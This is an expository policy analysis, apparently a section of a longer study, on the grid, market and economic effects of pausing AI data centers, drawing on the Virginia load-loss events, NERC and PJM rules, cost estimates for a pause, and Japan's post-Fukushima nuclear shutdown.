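Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When a large load disappears, the plants briefly produce too much, and the excess energy makes their generators spin faster. In North America the grid's frequency then rises above its normal 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Capacitor banks and other equipment that operators installed to support voltage under heavy load then push it too high.

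This happened in northern Virginia on 10 July 2024. The *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, traces the event to a failed part on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's automatic switches tried repeatedly to restore service, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

The data centers' own protection systems switched them to backup power. Many had a control that counted voltage dips and disconnected the site after three within a minute. Most of the 1,500 MW of load left the grid on the third dip, and about 1,260 MW stayed off for hours because staff had to reconnect it by hand. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz, and voltage reached 7 percent above normal. Operators switched off capacitor banks to lower the voltage.

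A larger event followed in the same area on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026) reports in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* that about 3,800 MW of load left the grid after another line fault, and frequency reached 60.092 Hz. Wharton works for PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC.

The data centers disconnected in two waves about a minute apart. The first wave caused the second by raising voltage, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. PJM brought generation and demand back into balance within nine minutes. In a planned shutdown, switching off one group of data centers too quickly could likewise disconnect others, including sites that governments meant to keep running for hospitals.

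### What regulators have required since

NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (May 2026) asked grid companies to take seven steps, including finding out how quickly each data center can raise or lower its demand and setting up direct communication with its operators. Companies had to report their progress but face no penalty for ignoring the steps.

On 16 July, six days before the larger event, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more with high-voltage connections. NERC submitted its proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The first set doesn't specify which disturbances a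 data center must withstand, and NERC expects to add those limits in 2027.

PJM moved faster, proposing limits on 16 November that would take effect on 16 January 2027 and give existing sites a year to comply, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). A September version, PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), would require a site to stay connected for a quarter of a second even if voltage fell below half its normal level. A site whose controls count voltage dips would have to tolerate at least six in 90 seconds. A data center that met both limits would probably have stayed connected in July 2024.

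Texas has had its own rule in force since 1 August 2026, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon. These rules are designed to prevent accidental disconnections. PJM still has to write limits on how fast a data center may deliberately change its demand. *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), from California's grid operator, CAISO, includes such a limit. For now, a pause order would therefore need to specify how fast data centers should reduce their demand.

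### How fast could a shutdown go?

The two Virginia events give a rough measure of how the eastern grid responds:

- July 2024: 1,500 MW ÷ 0.047 Hz ≈ 32,000 MW per hertz
- July 2026: 3,800 MW ÷ 0.092 Hz ≈ 41,000 MW per hertz

The results vary partly because frequency is never exactly 60 Hz before a disconnection. If all of the roughly 10,000 MW of large computing sites that PJM serves disconnected together, frequency would rise by about 0.24 to 0.31 Hz. PJM's draft would expect data centers to keep running normally up to 61.2 Hz, so frequency alone might not cause a second wave of disconnections. Voltage is the greater danger because it rises most where data centers are close together.

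Other grids can withstand less sudden loss of load. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has identified 3,200 MW as the most it can lose suddenly while keeping frequency stable. That is the load of about 27 reference campuses.

A cautious plan for PJM could remove 500 MW of load at a time, a third of what it lost in July 2024. Each step would raise frequency by about 0.016 Hz. Operators would then wait 30 minutes, the time NERC's rules allow for restoring balance. PJM needed less than a third of that time in 2026. At 1,000 MW an hour, switching off all 10,000 MW would take ten hours.

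Areas with many data centers should reduce their load more slowly. Data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, draw up to 4,248 MW, according to Wharton's presentation. At half the regional pace, they would take about eight and a half hours to power down. Operators could switch off capacitor banks between steps. Starting in the morning would help, because rising demand from homes and offices would partly replace the lost load. These are rough limits, and grid operators would need to test them in simulations before anyone relied on them.

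Unplugging machines by hand would probably be slow enough to stay within these limits. Ten crews need about 18 hours to disconnect the reference campus. If 83 such campuses, or 10,000 MW, started together, demand would fall by about 560 MW an hour. The decline would be this gradual only if the machines kept drawing power until the crews reached them. If each campus stopped all its computing jobs at once, its demand would fall from 120 MW to about 30 MW almost immediately. The jobs therefore have to stop in stages too. Operators could run meaningless calculations on some racks for a few hours to keep demand from falling too fast.

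If the signing bodies withheld the single weekly signature in Buterin's scheme, every covered chip could stop at the same moment. This is a serious weakness for the grid, because the world's 40 million H100-equivalents and their cooling draw about 46,000 MW. Petrie's licenses could instead expire at different times for different chips, and a version of Buterin's scheme could slow chips down gradually.

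In an emergency, governments might accept a faster shutdown. PJM lost 3,800 MW in about a minute in 2026 and kept the grid running. But on a mild night with low demand, many power plants would already be near their minimum output and couldn't reduce it much further.

### Cheaper power and plants without buyers

Once the machines were off, wholesale electricity prices would probably fall. Grid operators generally run the cheapest plants first, so lower demand lets them leave the most expensive ones idle. How much prices fell would depend on fuel costs and how much power AI had been using in each region.

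PJM also pays power plants to be available in future years. Its July 2026 auction for 2028–29 fell 6,831 MW short of what the region needs, even at the maximum price of $325 per megawatt-day, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. Removing all 10,000 MW of large computing load would turn that shortage into a surplus of about 3,200 MW, while removing half would leave a shortage of about 1,800 MW. The 10,000 MW includes ordinary data centers and cryptocurrency mines, so a pause aimed only at AI might not end the shortage.

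Customers wouldn't benefit from lower auction prices right away, because PJM has already set the price for 2028–29. In a later auction of the same size, a fall of $100 per megawatt-day would save them

138,318 MW × $100 × 365 ≈ $5 billion a year.

Power plant owners would lose the same amount. Plants with long-term buyers would still receive their contract price if the buyer could pay, so Three Mile Island's revenue would depend more on Microsoft's finances than on market prices. A developer building in the hope of finding a data center customer would be at much greater risk. PJM expects demand to grow by about 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, and data centers account for roughly 30,000 MW of that, according to POWER Magazine. Without that demand, lenders would have little reason to finance many of the planned plants.

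Old plants might also close earlier. About 15,000 MW of generation has retired in PJM's region since 2022. A government that expected the machines to be switched back on might pay some plants to stay available, which would add to the public cost of a pause.

### Who pays for unused lines?

A utility still has to pay for a transmission line when nobody uses it. If data centers stop paying toward it, regulators usually have to choose between raising other customers' rates and making the utility's shareholders absorb the loss.

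For the reference campus, the 85 percent rule leaves a gap of $3.2 million a year between the normal demand charge and the minimum. Without a minimum, the gap would be $21.4 million. For 83 campuses, or 10,000 MW, that becomes:

| Minimum-payment rule | Yearly gap |
|---|---|
| All sites pay 85 percent | $270 million |
| Half the sites pay 85 percent, half have no minimum | $1.0 billion |
| No minimum anywhere | $1.8 billion |

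The largest figure is about $27 a year for each of the 67 million people in PJM's region. Some older sites, including those AEP Ohio exempts, have no large-load minimum, so the middle row is probably more realistic than the first. A fall of $35 per megawatt-day in PJM's auction price would offset even the largest gap for the region as a whole, but the savings would be spread across 13 states while the unpaid bills would be concentrated near the idle campuses.

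Households already pay for some of this construction. Long and Behr report that an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental group, estimated that customers in seven PJM states would pay at least $3.1 billion to expand the grid for data centers under PJM's 2025 plan. Virginia's share was $1.4 billion. Those customers could still be paying for the new lines while the data centers sat idle.

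The US Energy Department wants PJM to track projects that owners delay, reduce or cancel, which could help regulators charge the right customers for new generation (Howland 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The same records could show which idle campuses were still paying their share during a pause.

### Keeping the connection

An owner that kept paying its minimum charge would normally keep its contracted grid capacity. Before the tariff took effect, developers hoped to connect about 30,000 MW of proposed projects to AEP Ohio's grid, according to News From The States. Factories and other customers might press regulators to give them the idle capacity, especially if the pause looked likely to last.

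AEP Ohio lets a customer transfer up to 25 percent of its contract capacity, or 30 MW for the reference campus, to another customer on the same tariff. This would help little in a pause, because the tariff covers only data centers and most of them would be idle too. A wider rule could let factories use the capacity until the campus restarts, but few would invest on those terms.

PJM has proposed studying new grid connection requests in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A campus that lost its connection and had to wait that year would owe $192 million in interest, about ten times its minimum power bill. A pause law could let owners keep their connection rights as long as they kept paying the utility.

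### Bringing the load back

During restart, frequency and voltage would fall if data centers returned faster than power plants could increase output. After the 2024 event, NERC advised grid operators to limit reconnection speed in their agreements with large customers. The pace suggested for the shutdown, 500 MW every half hour, is also a reasonable starting point for restart, if enough generation is available.

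Warm campuses need the closest coordination. Each can go from 30 MW to 120 MW as soon as its jobs start, so 83 of them could add 7,500 MW within minutes. Cold campuses would restart over months as crews became available.

The season of the restart also matters. PJM's demand peaked at 162,713 MW during a heat wave on 2 July 2026 (Dajewski, 2026, *June Hot Weather Operations*). Another 10,000 MW would add about 6 percent to that peak, and the region was already short of capacity for future years. Restarting in autumn would give operators several months before the next summer peak. But if developers had canceled power plants during the pause, a few months wouldn't be enough to replace them, and regulators might have to keep some campuses off after the pause had legally ended.

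Many sites would also restart under stricter rules. If federal regulators approve PJM's proposal on schedule, existing data centers would have to comply by January 2028, which would fall within a two-year pause that began in 2027. Savalia warns that some existing equipment can't meet such requirements and that some design changes take years. Owners could replace equipment while their sites are idle, but NERC recommends testing a site's response to voltage changes with the computing equipment running. Owners would therefore need the inspectors' permission to switch on enough racks for the test, or would have to add the test to the restart schedule.

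## What would a shutdown cost the wider economy?

A worldwide pause would also hurt people who own no accelerators. Builders and equipment makers would lose orders, users would lose AI services, and falling share prices would probably make shareholders spend less. The estimates below put the combined loss from a one-year pause between 0.3 and 2.7 percent of world output. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how financial markets would react.

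### New orders stop

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up spending and subtracting imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

If the reference campus is in the United States and all its computing hardware comes from abroad, the $2.5 billion spent on hardware raises investment and imports by the same amount, so it adds nothing to US GDP. The $1.5 billion spent on buildings, cooling and power adds its full value if American companies do all the work. Under these assumptions, canceling a second such campus would cost the US economy $1.5 billion of output, or 37.5 percent of what the owner would have spent. The true share could be lower, because some cooling and power equipment also comes from abroad, or higher, because American companies earn part of the price of the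 hardware.

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 percent (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

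Subtracting those imports when calculating GDP only cancels equipment that statisticians had already added as investment, so the Russian newspaper Kommersant was mistaken in November 2026 to treat them as a drag of about 1.5 percentage points on growth. The quarter was also unusual because some buyers imported early to avoid a 15 percent tariff due on 4 December.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjust for trade. They find that AI contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 through early 2026, though the contribution varied widely by quarter because imports came in bursts.

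Other estimates of how much AI investment adds to U.S. growth range from almost nothing to more than a percentage point. The investment bank Goldman Sachs has published several, including one of about 0.1 points, reported in 方's *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩* (2026). Its forecasts for 2027 are reported in Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). The highest estimate, 1.3 points, is from Torsten Slok of Apollo, reported in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

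| Estimate | AI investment's contribution to US growth | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, recent growth | About 0.1 points | 方 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2027, without semiconductors | 0.2 points | Reuters |
| Goldman Sachs, 2027, with semiconductors | 0.6 points | Reuters |
| Apollo, recent growth | About 1.3 points | EconoTimes |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Goldman Sachs says official statistics undercount investment in semiconductors, so it gives two figures for 2027.

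None of these numbers measures what a halt would cost, because growth depends on the change in spending, while a halt removes the whole amount. If AI investment stayed at $900 billion a year, it would contribute nothing to growth, but stopping it would still take away $900 billion of orders. Reuters reports that Goldman Sachs expects US spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to pass that yearly rate by the end of 2026 and to reach $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027. With the reference campus's domestic share and a US economy of about $32 trillion, a complete halt would directly remove

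$900 billion × 0.375 ≈ $338 billion,

or about 1 percent of US output.

An imported server adds nothing to US GDP, but it adds to output in Taiwan, South Korea or wherever else its parts come from, so a global estimate includes the whole $900 billion. Some of the waste in a pause would not show up in GDP. If governments paid factories to make chips for a sealed stockpile, statisticians would record normal production even though nobody could use the chips.

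### Existing services disappear

The rent that customers pay for accelerators gives a rough value for the services they provide. The world's 40 million H100-equivalents would fill about 381 reference campuses, with a combined computing load of 38,100 MW. At the five-year contract prices that Cape Fear Advisors found, this capacity rents for

38,100 × $9.7 million ≈ $370 billion a year

at the low end and $712 billion at the high end.

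OpenAI's figures suggest that the low end is realistic. The company said its revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, when it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing. That much computing would cost about $18 billion at $9.7 million per megawatt. At the high price it would cost $36 billion, and investors would have to cover the amount that exceeded revenue.

Adding developers' revenue to these rents would count some of the same money twice, since developers pay the rent partly from what users pay them. Total cloud revenue would also overstate the loss. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at about $107 billion in the third quarter of 2025, but much of that was for ordinary servers that a well-targeted pause would leave on.

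Computing for research and training doesn't serve anyone immediately. Suppose half of the capacity serves users, and that this half is worth $185 billion to $356 billion a year. As shown earlier, a 90 percent cut could then leave users with 20 percent of their former service, if they got all the surviving capacity. The loss also depends on who gets that capacity. The last row below assumes that authorities pick out the most valuable fifth of requests, and that these are worth 40 percent of the total.

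| How governments use the surviving 10 percent | Yearly loss, low rents | Yearly loss, high rents |
|---|---|---|
| None of it serves users | $185 billion | $356 billion |
| It serves an average mix of requests | $148 billion | $285 billion |
| It serves the most valuable requests | $111 billion | $214 billion |

Permitted uses could therefore save 40 percent of the value with a tenth of the machines. Buterin's all-or-nothing signature couldn't do this deliberately.

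Rent does not include the harm to businesses that depend on AI. Most US firms could probably cope. Gowder, summarizing a Federal Reserve note, reports that about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity was still small. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, and dependence has probably grown since.

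A survey of executives supports the same conclusion. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. Executives reported gains mainly from innovation and extra demand, and less from cutting costs. A pause would slow a company that used AI to develop products faster, but the company could keep operating. A company that had replaced its customer service staff with AI would have to hire and train people quickly.

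Firms would also save what they now pay for AI. Jessica Rindels of Goldman Sachs noted in August 2026 that firms using AI services still spent little on them and had funded about two-thirds of that spending by cutting other expenses. They could reverse some of those cuts during a pause. Software companies would find a pause hardest, because their programmers would lose tools that now do much of the coding.

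### Share prices fall

Shareholders tend to spend less when their shares lose value. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that this matters more than usual in 2026. US consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the third quarter, although total wages had risen only 0.6 percent after inflation over the previous year. He thinks richer households were probably spending their stock market gains.

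The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* of January 2026 includes a scenario in which AI's productivity gains disappoint investors, AI share prices fall moderately and credit becomes harder to get. World growth in 2026 would then be 0.4 percentage points lower than in the IMF's main forecast.

Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-highest official, described a much worse case in *The Economist* in October 2025. She assumed a crash as severe as the one that followed the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. American households would lose about $20 trillion and foreign investors about $15 trillion. US consumption growth would fall by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about 2 points, before any fall in investment. With US consumption at about $21 trillion, her figures imply that each dollar of lost wealth reduces household spending by

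3.5 percent × $21 trillion ÷ $20 trillion ≈ 3.7 cents.

The dot-com crash did less harm to the economy than one might expect from these numbers. The Nasdaq Composite fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002, but the US recession of 2001 was short and mild. Shares are worth much more relative to the economy now, so the same percentage fall would probably do more damage.

Financial markets could also spread the losses. According to Morningstar, the Bank of England warned in November 2026 that a severe fall in share prices could push international investors to sell government bonds and other assets. Recent swings in AI shares hadn't had much effect on other markets, though some hedge funds had made the swings worse by cutting their borrowing.

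Unlike in these scenarios, customers would still want the computing during a temporary pause. They would compete for scarce capacity, and owners could expect them to come back, whereas in a crash demand disappears and owners cut prices to attract whoever is left. If hardware progress stopped too, a one-year-old accelerator would lose about 17 percent of its remaining value over two idle years, so a well-informed investor would have no reason to treat it as worthless.

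A pause would be worse than a crash in other ways. Owners would lose nearly all their revenue at once, whereas in a crash they could still rent out their machines at lower prices. Users would lose their services instead of getting them at a discount. Central banks could lower interest rates to support other spending, but that wouldn't replace the lost computing capacity.

How far share prices fell would depend largely on whether investors believed the restart date. If they expected governments to extend the pause, or feared that the danger that prompted it would lead to permanent limits, prices could fall as far as in Gopinath's scenario.

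### Would it cause a recession?

Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, told CNBC in October 2026 that if the United States adopted some sort of moratorium on new data centers, "we will be in a recession". He argued that much of the economy depended on the AI buildout, according to Compute Forecast's *BlackRock’s Larry Fink Warns AI Data Center Halt Risks Recession* (2026). Idling existing data centers would be a larger shock, because users would also lose the services those centers provide.

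He returned to the subject after Democrats won the November midterm elections. 凤凰网's *贝莱德CEO警告：若加强AI监管，美国经济或陷衰退* (2026) reports his warning that stricter AI regulation could cause a recession, and his estimate that the United States alone needs another $7 trillion to $9 trillion of AI investment. BlackRock has a direct interest because it helps finance that investment. Reuters reported that Goldman Sachs saw only limited risk to AI investment from the election.

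The direct loss from a complete halt, about 1 percent of US output, probably wouldn't cause a recession on its own, because the economy grew at an average annual rate of a little over 3 percent in the second and third quarters. A stock market crash would take away another 2 points by Gopinath's estimate, bringing growth close to zero, and laid-off workers who cut their spending could push it lower. Fink's prediction is therefore plausible if markets also crash.

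His critics can also argue that workers, electricity and money would move to other uses. Baker reports that AI projects are drawing builders away from other work and that businesses in parts of the country can't find enough construction workers. Investment in buildings other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. Prices of computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. A pause would make builders and computers easier to get, and power would probably become cheaper in regions with many data centers.

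Borrowing could become cheaper too. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by about one percentage point over the previous year, and Baker says most observers blame AI spending for most of the rise. He isn't sure, since investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep short-term rates higher. The Bank of England thinks AI borrowing may be helping to push up interest rates worldwide. If AI is raising rates, a pause could help housing, which fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter as mortgage rates rose.

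Rindels's research weakens this argument. She found only limited signs nationwide that data centers had displaced other construction, because work on subsidized factories was declining at the same time. If AI displaced few projects, there are few waiting to hire the workers who were building data centers. She also found that hyperscalers had paid for much of their AI investment by buying back fewer shares. They might increase buybacks again during a pause, which would support share prices but wouldn't create jobs for electricians.

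Shifting workers and investment to other uses would also take time. A developer needs months to plan an apartment building and get permits, and lower interest rates take about a year to have much effect. A worker who expects the data centers to reopen soon has little reason to retrain or move. These shifts would therefore offset a smaller share of the loss in a one-year pause than in a long one, even though the short pause would do less total damage.

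### Construction jobs and local taxes

Building a data center takes far more people than running it. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs up to about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running. Job losses from a pause would therefore be largest at unfinished sites. Letting builders finish the shells, cooling and power equipment, which the owners would need at restart anyway, could save many of those jobs.

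Rindels puts data centers at 9 percent of US private nonresidential construction. With that market at about $740 billion a year, data centers account for roughly $67 billion. The whole US construction industry takes in about $265,000 per employee, so this spending supports

$67 billion ÷ $265,000 ≈ 250,000 jobs,

or about 0.16 percent of US employment. This leaves out factory workers who make transformers and chillers, as well as crews building power plants for the data centers. A loss of that size would hardly change the national unemployment rate, but it could be severe in a small town where builders fill the hotels and restaurants.

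Tax revenue is even more concentrated. In the five Virginia localities with the most established data center markets, the commission found that data centers provided from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. Much of that money comes from a yearly tax on the value of computer equipment. Owners owe this tax whether or not the machines run, so a pause wouldn't end it immediately.

Tax revenue from the equipment would still shrink as it aged. Suppose a county taxes equipment at 4 percent of its assessed value, and assesses it at 50 percent of its original cost in the first year, 40 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third. The reference campus would owe $50 million, then $40 million, then $30 million. Newer machines normally make up for this decline, but during a pause the county would have to raise other taxes or cut services. The tax would also be another large bill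 for an owner without revenue, although many places exempt data centers or tax them less.

Removing the hardware could reduce the county's tax revenue further, because another county might collect the tax if the racks were in a warehouse there on the assessment date. Local governments would therefore have a reason to prefer sealing the racks in place.

### Unequal losses between countries

The United States would lose the most services and stock market wealth, but it imports much of its data center equipment, so foreign suppliers would bear much of the fall in orders. Taiwan would bear more of that fall than the United States. TSMC sells about $128 billion of chips a year for high-performance computing. At its gross margin of 67.7 percent, it keeps about $87 billion of that after production costs, equal to about 9 percent of Taiwan's roughly $1 trillion economy. Taiwan's loss would be smaller,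 because not all of those chips are for AI and some of TSMC's factories are abroad.

South Korea's economy depends on memory chips. Soto and colleagues estimate that Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70 percent of the world's DRAM and a dominant share of its high-bandwidth memory. If the two companies made 70 percent of the $35 billion of high-bandwidth memory sold in 2025, their sales were about $25 billion, or 1.3 percent of South Korea's GDP. That percentage of GDP is probably higher now, after a year of shortages and rising prices. Memory makers could offset some of the loss by switching some production to memory for phones and PCs.

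China would probably lose a smaller share of its output than Taiwan or the United States, because its economy depends less on AI investment. Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies, announced in 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, which is less than 0.1 percent of China's GDP a year. Other Chinese companies are investing too, and China's electronics factories would lose some export orders.

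### A low and a high estimate

The table below estimates how much a one-year pause would reduce world output. The low estimate uses Goldman Sachs's figure for US investment and assumes that only building work stops, because factories keep making chips for a stockpile. It also assumes that other spending replaces half of that loss, that governments keep the most valuable AI services running, and that shareholders lose $4 trillion, about as much as Nasdaq companies lost in one week of November 2026.

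The high estimate values the world's yearly chip output at the reference campus's prices, which with buildings comes to about $38,000 per H100-equivalent:

40 million × $38,000 ≈ $1.5 trillion.

It assumes that 90 percent of this investment stops and that other spending replaces only a fifth of the loss. All idled computing, including computing used for research, counts as lost output, and each dollar of lost service costs its users another 50 cents. Share prices fall as far as in Gopinath's scenario.

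The low estimate is close to the IMF's for a moderate correction. Almost 40 percent of the high estimate comes from falling share prices, so a believable restart date could reduce the damage more than any exemption for particular services. Neither estimate includes emergency government spending, interest rate cuts, or the growth AI might have brought in later years. The service figures already include owners' lost rent, so adding it separately would count it twice.

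| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly AI investment | $900 billion | $1,500 billion |
| Share that stops | 37.5 percent | 90 percent |
| Investment lost | $338 billion | $1,350 billion |
| Replaced by other spending | $169 billion | $270 billion |
| **Net loss of investment** | **$169 billion** | **$1,080 billion** |
| Yearly rental value of AI computing | $370 billion | $712 billion |
| Share counted as current output | 50 percent | 100 percent |
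| Share of that value lost | 60 percent | 90 percent |
| Services lost | $111 billion | $641 billion |
| Further losses to users | None | $320 billion |
| **Total loss of services** | **$111 billion** | **$961 billion** |
| Fall in share values | $4,000 billion | $35,000 billion |
| Spending lost per dollar of wealth | 3.7 cents | 3.7 cents |
| **Loss of consumer spending** | **$148 billion** | **$1,295 billion** |
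| **Total** | **$428 billion** | **$3,336 billion** |
| Share of world output, at $125 trillion | 0.3 percent | 2.7 percent |

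## What does Japan's nuclear shutdown show?

The cost estimates so far assume that a pause ends on time. Japan shut down a large and expensive industry for safety reasons without deciding to give it up. Its nuclear reactors stopped after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. The first reactor to restart under new safety rules did so more than four years later, and most had not restarted by late 2026.

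### From 54 reactors to none

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's 54 reactors produced nearly 30 percent of its electricity, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan’s TEPCO Restarts Nuclear Reactor for First Time Since Fukushima Disaster* (2026). On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the power supplies at Tokyo Electric Power Company's (Tepco's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. The cooling failed and the fuel in several reactors melted.

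No single order closed the other plants. The prime minister asked the owner of Hamaoka, a plant in an earthquake zone, to shut it. Most other reactors ran until their next maintenance stop, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan*. Reactors had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and now they did not restart. In July 2011 the government began requiring "stress tests", which simulated earthquakes, floods and power cuts. Operators had to pass the first stage and win local approval before restarting. The last reactor stopped in May 2012, 14 months after the accident. By then, the default had changed from keeping reactors running to keeping them off until several authorities agreed to a restart.

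The government could still act quickly when it chose to. In April 2012 it approved restarting two reactors at the Ohi plant, which ran from July 2012 until routine maintenance in September 2013. By then a new, independent regulator had issued stricter rules. No reactor ran again until Sendai 1, in southwestern Japan, restarted in August 2015.

A change of government did not speed up the restarts much. The Liberal Democratic Party, which wanted to restart the reactors, won 294 of the 480 seats in the lower house in December 2012. The first restart under the new rules came two years and eight months later.

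The table combines the World Nuclear Association's counts with a later change. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the owner of Hamaoka withdrew its application to restart two reactors.

| Status in late 2026 | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Wrecked in the accident | 4 |
| Retired since | 17 |
| Restarted | 15 |
| Idle, with an application to restart | 8 |
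| Idle, with no application | 10 |

Of the 50 reactors that the accident did not wreck, 15, or 30 percent, have restarted under the new rules. About half of those were back in commercial operation by June 2018, more than seven years after the accident. One of the eight remaining applications, for Tsuruga 2, has little chance of approval because the regulator concluded in 2024 that an active fault runs under the site.

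### What the shutdown cost

Utilities replaced most of the lost power by burning imported gas, coal and oil, often in old plants that had been idle. Fossil fuels' share of Japan's electricity rose from 62 to 88 percent in four years. Most of the figures below come from the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. Japan's fiscal year starts in April.

| Cost | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
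| Extra fuel | ¥2.3 trillion, ¥3.1 trillion and ¥3.6 trillion | Fiscal 2011, 2012 and 2013 |
| Cost of generating a kilowatt-hour | Up from ¥8.6 to ¥13.5 | Fiscal 2012 |
| Losses at the utilities | About ¥1 trillion a year | Early years of the shutdown |
| Safety upgrades at eight companies | ¥1.9 trillion ($17 billion) | Fiscal 2011 to March 2017 |

These amounts overlap, since the utilities lost money mainly because they paid for the fuel before they could raise prices. The ¥3.6 trillion was worth about $35 billion at the time. Fuel prices also affected the bill. The Institute of Energy Economics, a Japanese research body, estimated in 2016 that idling one gigawatt of nuclear capacity for a year added ¥60 billion to fuel costs. For the 44.6 gigawatts left after the accident, that comes to

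44.6 × ¥60 billion ≈ ¥2.7 trillion,

a quarter less than in fiscal 2013, when oil and gas cost much more.

The imports helped push Japan's trade deficit to a record ¥2.5 trillion ($32 billion) in the first half of 2012. Spending on liquefied natural gas rose from about $20 billion in 2010 to $70 billion in 2013. Business groups pressed for early restarts. The largest, Keidanren, warned that industries that use a lot of power would stop investing in Japan.

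Average electricity prices rose about 25 percent for households and 38 percent for industry between fiscal 2010 and 2014, according to government figures. The shutdown caused only part of this increase. Household prices in the Tokyo region rose 38 percent between January 2011 and December 2014, but they also rose 14 percent in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. By that comparison, the shutdown accounted for very roughly 24 percentage points of Tokyo's increase.

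Upkeep of the idle plants is harder to pin down. A 2011 government estimate put operation and maintenance at ¥3.1 per kilowatt-hour for a 1,200 MW reactor that runs 70 percent of the time:

1,200,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.7 × ¥3.1 ≈ ¥23 billion a year.

An idle reactor avoids some of these costs, so ¥23 billion a year is an upper limit on its upkeep. For the whole fleet, the limit is about ¥850 billion a year. The same model reactor cost ¥420 billion to build, so annual upkeep could reach 5 percent of its construction cost. Cold-idle upkeep at the reference campus is about 0.5 percent of its capital cost a year, excluding the minimum power bill.

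Safety upgrades cost $700 million to $1 billion per reactor, and some owners never got the money back. The owner of Hamaoka spent ¥400 billion on a sea wall rising to 22 metres above sea level. In January 2026 it emerged that the company had falsified earthquake data, and its president and chairman resigned in September when it withdrew its application to restart the plant. Other owners chose not to upgrade. The owner of Ikata 1 retired the 39-year-old reactor rather than pay ¥170 billion for the work.

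### Deaths linked to dearer electricity

The shutdown may also have killed people indirectly, by raising electricity prices. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) covers 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Each region had a single power company, which needed government permission to raise household prices. Prices rose most where the company had relied heavily on nuclear power and replaced it with expensive fuel. Households had not caused these differences, so Neidell and colleagues could use them to estimate the effects of higher prices.

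They first found that households used less electricity one to two months after a price rise, especially in winter. They then compared monthly temperatures with death rates and tested whether cold weather killed more people when electricity was expensive. It did. They attribute at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. The cities hold 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national total would be

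1,280 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 4,600 deaths.

The published paper compares this with a projected 130 deaths from the accident's radiation. The abstract of an earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), said that the decision to stop the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. The published abstract leaves that out.

He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, calculate that higher prices explain only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use. The government had also asked people to save electricity, with summer targets of up to 15 percent, and suggested setting air conditioners at 28°C or using fans instead. They compared regions with different targets and found that more people died in extreme temperatures where the targets were higher. They estimate that the campaigns caused about 7,700 early deaths a year.

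The two studies differ on the season as well as the scale. Neidell and colleagues found that prices had little effect on deaths in hot weather, while He and Tanaka found the greatest danger in summer. Both may be right, since a public campaign against air conditioning could change summer behavior in ways that a modest price rise did not. Their totals should not be added, because some deaths could appear in both.

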